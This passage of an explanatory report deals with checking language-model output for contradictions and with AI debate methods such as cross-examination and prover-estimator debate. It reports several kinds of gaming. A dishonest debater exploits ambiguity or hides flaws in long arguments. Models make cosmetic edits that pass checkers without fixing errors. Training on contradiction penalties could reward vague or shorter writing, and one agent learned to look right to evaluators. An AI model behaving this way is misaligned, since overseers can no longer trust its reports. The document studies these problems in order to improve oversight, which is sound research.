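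The best current models have little trouble revising a text when the feedback is accurate. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of words or a list of forbidden ones. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with a fully correct text in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, reached only 17.4%. Larger models didn't always do better, as Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

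Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed attempts included a draft identical to an earlier one, and models that had repeated a draft were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier drafts from the conversation often led the model to write a new one. In one test, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft next, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%. A program that sends contradictions back to the model should therefore stop after a repeated answer and try another method, such as looking up the disputed claim.

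Exact feedback, such as "delete four words", is also easier to act on than a contradiction. A model told only that its claims can't all be true still has to work out which one is false. It can always satisfy a consistency checker by deleting claims, whether or not it has found the mistake.

### Questioning a saved copy

Showing a model two contradictory statements it made lets it choose whichever interpretation removes the conflict. In the earlier example, a model recommends a weekday-only train for "any morning next week". When shown both statements, it can reply that it meant any weekday morning. That may be true, or the model may have made up the explanation to reconcile the two statements.

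A technique from research on AI debate avoids this. In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a human judge who knows less about the subject. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019, with people playing the models. They found that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim early on and later pick whichever meaning suited the argument.

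Barnes and Christiano describe their solution, cross-examination, in *Debate update*. The system saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't tailor its answer to that part.

In one example, a debater wrongly claims that there are five primes up to 10, reasoning that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The opponent asks a saved copy of the debater whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

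| Answer from the saved copy | Flaw that it exposes |
|---|---|
| It includes 5 | Both counts are right, but they count 5 twice, so the total isn't five |
| It doesn't include 5 | The only prime in the range is 7, so the second count is wrong |
| Different answers on different occasions | The debater has contradicted itself |

The same tactic works on less clear-cut questions. In a physics debate, one side argued that an iceberg sinks lower when trapped air escapes, so it displaces more water and the water spills over. The argument holds only if "the iceberg" includes the air in one step and excludes it in another. Asking a saved copy of the debater which meaning it intends forces the debater to give up one of the steps.

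Checking what an earlier statement meant is easier with a language model than with a person, because a program can reload the conversation exactly as it was. In the train example, the program would return to the turn with the recommendation and ask whether the recommendation covers Saturday, before telling the model about any contradiction. If the model answers yes, the contradiction is real. If it consistently answers no, the recommendation was badly worded and needs only a qualifier.

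Asking several times is useful because a language model's answers vary randomly. The debate rules allowed a debater to ask a saved copy the same question about ten times and show the judge any one of the answers. Outside a debate, picking one answer would be unfair because even a reliable model may give one odd answer in ten, so a checker should count all the answers.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical cases, but they give no controlled comparison. The main risk they identify is that a debater can evade a question by calling it badly framed and commit to nothing. They propose that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later, and that the opponent can quote the refusal. Cross-examination also depends on somebody knowing what to ask, which is a problem when neither side can find the flaw in a very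 long argument.

Hegde used a related method on the mathematics answers that contained no contradiction. A program turned the model's working into a formula, changed one number in the question and calculated the new result. The model then answered the changed question without seeing its earlier work. In the egg problem, if the model had used the same method again, raising the price from $2 to $5 would have changed its answer from $82 to $205. It answered $450, so its stated method didn't match what it did.

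The correct answer was $45, so the test showed that something was wrong but not what. Agreement was more informative than disagreement. Where the test was possible, 31.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 60.6% of those that passed. But the test also rejected 45.5% of the correct answers, mostly because the model got the changed question wrong. It would also miss any mistake the model made both times.

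### Cosmetic repairs

A cosmetic repair removes the contradiction from the text without correcting the mistake behind it. DeepSeek's weakened colouring rule is an example, because the solver's complaint disappeared and the answer was still wrong. The bridge report could go wrong in similar ways:

| Change to the report | Why it is cosmetic |
|---|---|
| "The bridge closed for repairs in 1974" becomes "the bridge later closed for repairs" | The text is consistent only because it no longer gives a date |
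| The model deletes the sentence about the closure but keeps "the 1974 closure cost local shops £2 million" | The deleted claim still follows from what is left |
| The model adds that one lane stayed open, without a source | An invented fact now connects the two claims |
| The model moves the closure to 1981, although the records say 1974 | It has changed a true claim to fit a false one |

A consistency checker would pass at least three of these. It might also pass the one about the shops if it compared only the sentences that first clashed. The checker should therefore check the whole text again, and somebody should look at what the model changed.

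Making a claim vaguer can be a real correction. If no source gives the date of the repairs, "later closed" is more honest than "1974". But it matters whether the model removed the date because it had no evidence or because the date caused the contradiction, and the revised sentence reads the same either way.

A model's explanation of its own mistake doesn't resolve the contradiction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared models' explanations of an error with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that they don't always match. A model may explain fluently where it went wrong and then make the same mistake in the next conversation.

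A better test is to ask the model the disputed question again in a new conversation, without the report. If the revised report gives 1981 as the year the bridge closed but the model still answers 1974, the repair probably changed only the wording. If the model answers 1981 every time, that is evidence that its answer is stable, but the date could still be wrong. Checking the bridge authority's records would settle the date, and where such a source exists, checking it usually takes less work than more questioning.

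### Penalising contradictions in training

Developers could try to train a model to avoid contradictions, for instance by lowering its reward whenever a checker finds one. Contradictions that the checker misses would go unpenalized. The model can reduce the penalty by getting its facts right, but also by writing less, using vaguer words or repeating a false claim consistently.

Writing less is particularly effective at reducing contradictions. If every pair of claims were equally likely to conflict, halving the number of claims in a long report would remove about three-quarters of the contradictions without making any claim more accurate.

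As an example of the general problem, Barnes and colleagues say that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to someone who knows no physics encourages answers that look good. They also mention a simulated agent that was doing the wrong thing but had learned to make it look right in the video clip that human evaluators saw.

Hegde's detector shows how this could happen with reasoning. It flagged 18.3% of correct answers, but only 12% of answers where the model carried out a wrong plan without slips. A developer who rewarded unflagged answers would therefore favour these wrong answers over some correct but untidy ones.

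However, training on traces that had passed VeriCoT's checks improved performance on ProofWriter. This suggests that selecting for consistency can improve the reasoning itself, at least on artificial problems where a solver can check every step. Using the same checks only as feedback barely changed accuracy.

General training can also reduce visible errors by making a model do less. Jiang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B came closer to adding or deleting the requested number of words. Qwen3 8B made fewer edits that moved the word count further from the target, but it also left the word count unchanged more often. A developer who counted only harmful edits would have seen both models improve.

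A developer can't tell from a falling contradiction rate alone which of these has happened. They would also need to measure how many answers are correct, how many specific claims the model makes, and how often a different checker finds contradictions. They can also test saved copies of the model. If the model's reports have become consistent but its copies still give conflicting answers about what the reports mean, the training has mainly changed how the model writes.

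## When the contradictory set is hard to isolate

The repairs in the previous section start from a short list of clashing claims. Some contradictions don't yield such a list, and for others, nobody can tell which claim on the list is false.

### A conflict that includes every claim

Suppose everyone in a factory works either the day shift or the night shift, and a report makes five claims about the staff:

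1. Anna and Ben work different shifts.
2. Ben and Carla work different shifts.
3. Carla and David work different shifts.
4. David and Eve work different shifts.
5. Eve and Anna work different shifts.

If Anna works days, Ben must work nights, Carla days, David nights and Eve days. Eve and Anna then work the same shift, which contradicts claim 5. The same contradiction follows if Anna works nights. The five claims form a parity chain, a loop that is inconsistent because it has an odd number of links. With four or six people, the claims would be consistent.

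Removing any one claim makes the rest consistent. Without claim 3, for example, Carla and David can both work days. The whole list is therefore the minimal inconsistent set, so a correct algorithm has to return every claim.

*Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), an earlier version of the QXR paper, uses a loop of three links to prove that checking pairs of claims isn't enough. A long enough loop defeats any method that checks a limited number of claims at once. A loop of 101 people has 101 claims, and any 100 of them are consistent. Deletion filtering makes 101 checks and discards nothing, and QuickXplain may need 202 checks to do the same. A judge that reads the whole list must keep count all the way round the loop. A solver does this easily, but it still returns all 101 claims.

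Outside facts can narrow the list quickly. A full trip round the loop ends on the shift where it started, so the real number of changes between shifts is even. The report claims 101 changes, so an odd number of its claims must be false. Suppose someone can look up individual shifts in the payroll records. The first 50 claims imply that Anna and the 51st person work the same shift. If the records show different shifts, an odd number of those 50 claims are false. If they show the same shift, an odd number of the other 51 are false. Repeatedly splitting the faulty part this way isolates one false claim after at most eight lookups, including Anna's.

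Conflicts this large may be rare. He et al. assume that most conflicts are very small, and a system that corrects computer programs provides some support for this. In *Kima*, Ajiro and Ueda (2000) derived constraints from each part of a program, such as which parts send data and which receive it, and isolated minimal inconsistent sets of them. Sets with more than ten members hardly ever appeared, and larger programs didn't have larger sets. Ajiro and Ueda attribute this to redundancy, because a program often uses the same procedure in several places and each use imposes the same constraints.

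Redundancy shortens a parity chain too. If the report on 101 people also says that Anna and the 50th person work different shifts, the smallest conflict falls from 101 claims to 53. A report that connects its facts in several ways should be easier to check than one that mentions each connection once. But the evidence from Kima comes from formal constraints on programs, and the same may not hold for prose.

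### More conflicts than anyone can list

Repetition can also multiply the conflicts. Suppose ten claims form one conflict and the report's summary rephrases all ten. A minimal inconsistent set can include either version of each claim, so the report has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conflicts but only one underlying problem.

The table compares this report with two others that also make 20 claims. In the last report, each claim says that a different person travelled in a nine-seat minibus, on a trip where everyone had a seat. The number of seats is background knowledge.

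| The 20 claims | Minimal inconsistent sets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clashing claims, each made twice | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten separate contradictory pairs | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 passengers for nine seats | 184,756 | 167,960 |

In the minibus report, the minibus holds only nine passengers, so every selection of ten claims is a minimal conflict. No list of 20 claims can have more minimal conflicts, because one minimal conflict never contains another. The second row shows that even a few conflicts can allow a huge number of repairs, since a program can keep either claim from each pair.

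Numbers this large make it impractical to list every conflict before choosing what to delete. He and colleagues point out that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long on some inputs. This is true even if the conflicts are already listed, because finding the smallest hitting set for a list is also NP-hard. For logical formulas, deciding whether a particular claim belongs to any minimal conflict is thought to be even harder, because it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that includes all of NP.

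The paper also states that verifying consistency takes exponentially many questions to the judge in the worst case. This is true if the judge can read only part of the text at a time. If a report has 100 claims and the judge can read 50 at once, a conflict might consist of any 50 of them, so there are about 10²⁹ selections to check. The claim doesn't hold for the perfect judge that the paper defines, which accepts sets of any size and could check the whole text with one question.

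A practical checker has to avoid making the full list. It can find one conflict, repair it and check again, but for the minibus this would take 11 rounds and delete 11 passengers who may all have travelled. Kima groups the minimal sets that point to the same clause of a program, then looks for a correction to the group as a whole. Grouping the minibus conflicts in a similar way would show the user one problem, 20 passengers for nine seats, and the user might find that the number of seats was wrong.

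### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a small conflict is hard to isolate with an unreliable judge, because the search requires many judgments and each one determines what to check next. If 40 judgments are independent and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

One wrong answer from the judge can make QuickXplain return the wrong claims. In the earlier example of the meeting and the audit, claims 2, 5 and 7 clash. QuickXplain first checks claims 1 to 4, which are consistent. If the judge wrongly labels them inconsistent, the program drops claims 5 to 8 and makes six more checks within the first four, which the judge gets right. Every smaller selection is consistent, so the program treats all four claims as necessary to the contradiction and returns them. That set is consistent and contains only one of the three clashing claims.

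The opposite mistake, judging contradictory claims consistent, is less damaging at some steps. If the judge wrongly called claims 1 to 7 consistent in the third check, the program would return the three contradictory claims plus the unrelated claim 8. But if the judge wrongly called the whole text consistent at the start, the search would never begin.

He and colleagues analyse what happens when a program asks each question several times and takes a majority vote. Let α be the chance that the judge calls a consistent set inconsistent, and β the chance that it calls an inconsistent set consistent. If both are below one half and the r answers are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

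exp(−2rγ²), where γ = ½ − max(α, β)

With an error rate of 5%, γ is 0.45. The formula is cautious and requires 17 answers per question to guarantee a 95% chance of getting all 40 questions right, but calculating the probabilities directly shows that five are enough.

| Answers per question | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all 40 majorities are right | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
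| 1 | 5% | 13% | 40 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 75% | 120 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 95% | 200 |

Voting works only if the mistakes are independent. If a judge gets a particular set wrong 80% of the time, a majority vote over five answers will be wrong 94% of the time. He et al. acknowledge that a model's errors may be systematic, and their experiments use one answer per question. They suggest that asking different models may help more than asking one model repeatedly.

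Some of a judge's mistakes can be detected by comparing its verdicts. Adding claims never restores consistency, so if a judge calls a set inconsistent and then calls a larger set containing it consistent, at least one verdict is wrong. A program should also recheck the set the search returns. For a set of k claims, this takes k + 1 questions. One checks that the whole set is inconsistent, and the other k check that removing each claim on its own restores consistency. In the meeting example, a single correct answer about claims 1 to 4 would show that the result is false.

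### Consistent statements that models call contradictory

Some systematic mistakes have a recognisable cause. Consider three statements that refer to one another:

- A: Statement B is true.
- B: Statement C is false.
- C: Statement A is false and statement B is true.

This has exactly one solution, though it looks like a paradox. If B were false, C would have to be true, but C says that B is true. So B must be true, which makes C false and A true. This is consistent, because C says that A is false.

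*Phantom Paradoxes* tested four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 56 circular systems with one solution each. Each system had a twin with the same solution and almost the same wording. In the twin, fixed values replaced enough of the references to break the loop, so a model could work out the answer one step at a time. A third version restated the same conditions as a list of constraints that never mentioned truth.

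The models called the circular systems inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than the twins. The difference was 57.1 points for Gemma 2 9B and 43.8 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 11.6 for each of the other two models, and one of those two differences could have been chance. Replacing "true" and "false" with switches that are "on" or "off" made little difference, so the models were not just reacting to mentions of truth.

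The study also shows why voting can't fix this kind of error. Models usually process several prompts together, and the other prompts in a batch can slightly change an answer. In a rerun of 256 prompts, one at a time, 81 answers changed. Among the circular systems, 19 answers changed to "inconsistent" and 19 changed from it, so these changes cancelled out. The bias remained, with a gap of 27.3 points in the original answers and 30.5 in the new ones.

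Restating the systems as constraints reduced the false alarms by 36.4 points, but the models also answered fewer of them correctly.

| Version of the system | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Circular statements | 32% |
| Twin without the loop | 72% |
| Same conditions as constraints | 18% |

On 36 other systems with no solution, the models correctly reported that none existed in 64% of cases with the circular wording but only 16% with the constraint wording. The new wording made them less likely to report contradictions, including real ones. The paper recommends giving the constraints to a solver, which can instantly try all eight true/false combinations for the three statements above.

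Most reports contain nothing like these puzzles. The closest everyday equivalents are policies, contracts and specifications whose rules refer to one another. A judge may call those documents "inconsistent" only because it couldn't follow the references to the end.

### Claims that are each probably true

Some sets of claims conflict only when a checker ignores how certain each one is. In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author has good reason to believe every claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book must contain mistakes.

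Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. So the preface's statement that "at least one claim in this book is false" has a 63% chance of being true, and the author is right to include it. But that statement and the 100 claims can't all be true. Removing any one of the 101 statements makes the others consistent, so an algorithm would return all 101, as it does with the parity chain.

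A repair program that keeps the most probable claims would make this book worse. The preface has a probability of 0.63 and every other claim has 0.99, so the program would restore consistency by deleting the preface. The remaining text would be consistent but would lack the warning that readers need.

The contradiction disappears if each claim keeps its probability. A text can consistently say that each of 100 claims is 99% likely to be true and that at least one of them is probably false. A program that drops words such as "probably" when it extracts claims can therefore create a contradiction that the text doesn't contain.

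Checking probabilities also requires knowing how the claims depend on one another. Suppose each of 100 claims is 99% likely to be true. If they all come from one source, they may be either all true or all false, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 99%. If no two of them are ever false at the same time, that chance could be zero.

For example, a closed bridge might need five approvals before it can reopen in May, each with an 80% chance of arriving in time. A report might describe the chance of reopening in several ways.

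| Chance of reopening in May | Does it conflict with the approvals? |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | Yes, because reopening can't be likelier than any one of the approvals it needs |
| More likely than not | Only if the approvals are roughly independent, which would make the chance about 33% |
| About one in three | No |

A judge that is asked whether the statements can all be true might accept every version, since the bridge could reopen in each one. In the first version, the probabilities strictly contradict each other. The second is a contradiction only under an assumption about independence that the report may never state, so a checker should ask for that assumption before it reports a contradiction.

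### A known conflict with an unknown false claim

Sometimes a conflict is easy to isolate, but nobody can find the false claim in it. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in the human-judged debates described in the previous section, and they call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge and that nobody is known to have factored. Efficient tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can pick a suitable number X and make two claims:

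1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but to identify it they would have to find out which range contains a factor. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges, almost every range will contain no factor, so almost every claim the judge inspects will be true.

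The honest argument can look much the same to the judge. It relies on a long proof that the test for primes works, and the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, one side says that a long argument has a flaw but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be easy to find, whereas factors are hard to find. They found the problem more troubling in physics debates with human debaters. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

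Honest arguments in those debates were also long. In two partial examples, less than half of the argument already had around 30 steps. The largest disagreement over a single step was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. If the judge accepts 96% for each of 30 independent steps, the chance that the whole argument is right falls to about 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore defeat a correct argument without identifying any mistake.

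A general way to hide the flaw in an argument for a false claim F is to pick a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, because F is false. The next step is to split each assertion again with a new claim. For instance, a new claim B can be used to split "A" into "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Whenever A is false, exactly one of these two is false, and which one depends on whether B is true.

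Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Together they imply F, so a checker given that F is false will find a contradiction. But removing any one claim restores consistency, so the smallest contradictory set contains all of them.

Random checks rarely help when only a few steps in a long argument are flawed. Someone who checks 20 of 1,000 steps has a 2% chance of including the only flawed one, and needs to check 500 for an even chance. If the argument had 50 flawed steps, 20 checks would find at least one about 64% of the time. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checks can support an argument only if it is short, or if it would still be right with a few flawed steps.

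Cross-examining a saved copy of the debater doesn't solve the problem, because the meaning of each step may already be clear and neither side may know which one to question. The same difficulty can arise without dishonesty. A model might write a 1,000-step calculation and reach an answer that a simple test contradicts, but the test doesn't show which step is wrong.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

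Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely those claims are to be true. A debate then runs as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
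2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists claims that would settle the matter.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program checks whether the new probabilities fit the old one. The prover gains if they don't and it predicted the direction of the error, and loses if it predicted the wrong direction.
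5. The prover picks one of the claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that claim.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Suppose the prover supports a false answer with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and all ten together no chance, so the estimator can reject the answer without locating the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong. It will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 percentage points too low, so it gains little. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 percentage point.

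In earlier debates of this kind, the opponent had to choose a claim to attack and would usually have chosen a true one. In the new version, the prover has to show where the estimator is wrong.

The method makes two main assumptions about honest arguments. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up, and the argument must be stable, which means that small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if

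probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε and every way in which the errors might coincide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the studies on it. With 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and the drug loses its majority only if at least ten of them are wrong. If a random ten of the 40 are always wrong, each study has a one in four chance of being wrong and the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that fails if any one of them fails has a ρ of 10, because one random step could always be wrong while each step is wrong only a tenth of the time.

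The difference affects how long training takes. With three rounds and ten claims per round, an opponent that picked claims at random would reach a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 1,000. The number of debates the new method needs grows roughly as ρ³. That is 64 for the drug example, where ρ is 4, but 1,000 for the ten-step proof, which is no improvement over picking at random.

If an honest argument is unstable, the prover may lose even though its answer is right. The protection against false answers doesn't depend on stability, but it applies on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. It also requires an estimator that uses more computation than the prover. The bound on that computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten claims.

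The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the right answers, so nobody could run it on the hard questions debate is meant for. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. The paper has no experiments, and its July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

Critics praise the mathematics but doubt that it changes much about the original problem. A judge could always avoid false arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing this without also rejecting long, honest arguments, and the new method still rejects those that are unstable. Some knowledge may have no stable argument behind it. For example, a model that has learned a language only by reading might translate a sentence correctly but be unable to justify the translation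 in steps a person could check.

The critics also say that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, and that the people who debated physics might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical claims, where one false step invalidates the proof, and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

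### Living with an unresolved contradiction

When nobody can find the false claim, the simplest response is to lower confidence in the conclusions that depend on the conflicting claims, by an amount that depends on the size of the set. If exactly one of two claims is false and nothing favours either, each has a 50% chance of being true. If exactly one of 101 is false, each is still about 99% likely to be true. A conclusion that depends on ten of those claims has about a 90% chance of resting only on true ones, while a conclusion that depends on all 101 is unsupported because one of them is false. A checker should therefore attach its warning to the conclusions that depend on the conflicting claims, since marking all 101 claims as doubtful would give the reader very little information.

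A developer can also require arguments that are shorter or have intermediate results someone can check. If a calculation of 1,000 steps gives a testable result after every 50, the first failed test narrows the search to 50 steps. In an earlier form of debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague published in 2024, the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This avoids obfuscation but can take a huge amount of writing. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough for this kind of checking.

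Another option is to keep the contradiction and stop it from spreading. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a database contains the statements that a bridge closed in 1974 and that it did not. The first statement implies "the bridge closed in 1974 or the moon is cheese". The second rules out the first half, so the moon is cheese. Paraconsistent logics change the rules so that this argument fails, which lets a program keep using the rest of the database.

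*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) combines such a logic with a language model as judge. The program prompts the model twice for each basic claim, once to try to verify it and once to try to refute it.

| Can verify | Can refute | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |
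| No | No | Unknown |

In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts. The claim's status is therefore "unknown".

The researchers tested the method on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which a program inferred 712 more. The program found 92 contradictions, including the inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. It could still reason with the other statements. On two sets of factual questions, asking the model both to verify and to refute raised macro-F1 by about six percentage points compared with asking only once. But the method gives no answer when the model's replies conflict or are inconclusive, so part of the gain may come from skipping harder questions.

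Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's guarantees still hold when a language model supplies the basic facts, but those guarantees don't ensure that the model is right. The program also permanently stores the first verdict on each claim so that the facts can't change halfway through a proof, which means that mistaken verdicts are kept too. A doctor who wants to know whether a medicine is safe still needs someone to resolve the contradiction.

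A model's internal signals might show that something is inconsistent before the model writes an answer. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 short statements based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a shape that is both a square and a circle. Lee then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to separate coherent statements from the rest. At its best layer, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements reached at most 54%.

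The model's own answers were much less precise. It labeled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones and half of the 24 plain contradictions. Lee concludes that the model detects a problem more readily than it identifies what the problem is. Even the probe's result is uncertain, because Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for a problematic one, and the probe may have picked up a difference between the two groups other than coherence.

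The internal measurements in *Phantom Paradoxes* have a similar limit. A probe trained on true and false sums could read the answer fairly well on loop-free twins of the circular systems, but it did no better than chance on the circular systems themselves. It did hardly better on the lists of constraints, although the models seldom called those inconsistent. A weak signal may therefore mean only that the model has not yet computed the answer. A broader classifier was trained on three models and tested on the fourth, with each model left out in turn. It worked almost perfectly on two of the models and did worse than chance on the other two, so a developer would have to calibrate a detector for each model.

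A developer could use such a signal to choose which passages to send to a judge or solver. But neither study used long documents, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect a contradiction between pages 2 and 30 of a report.
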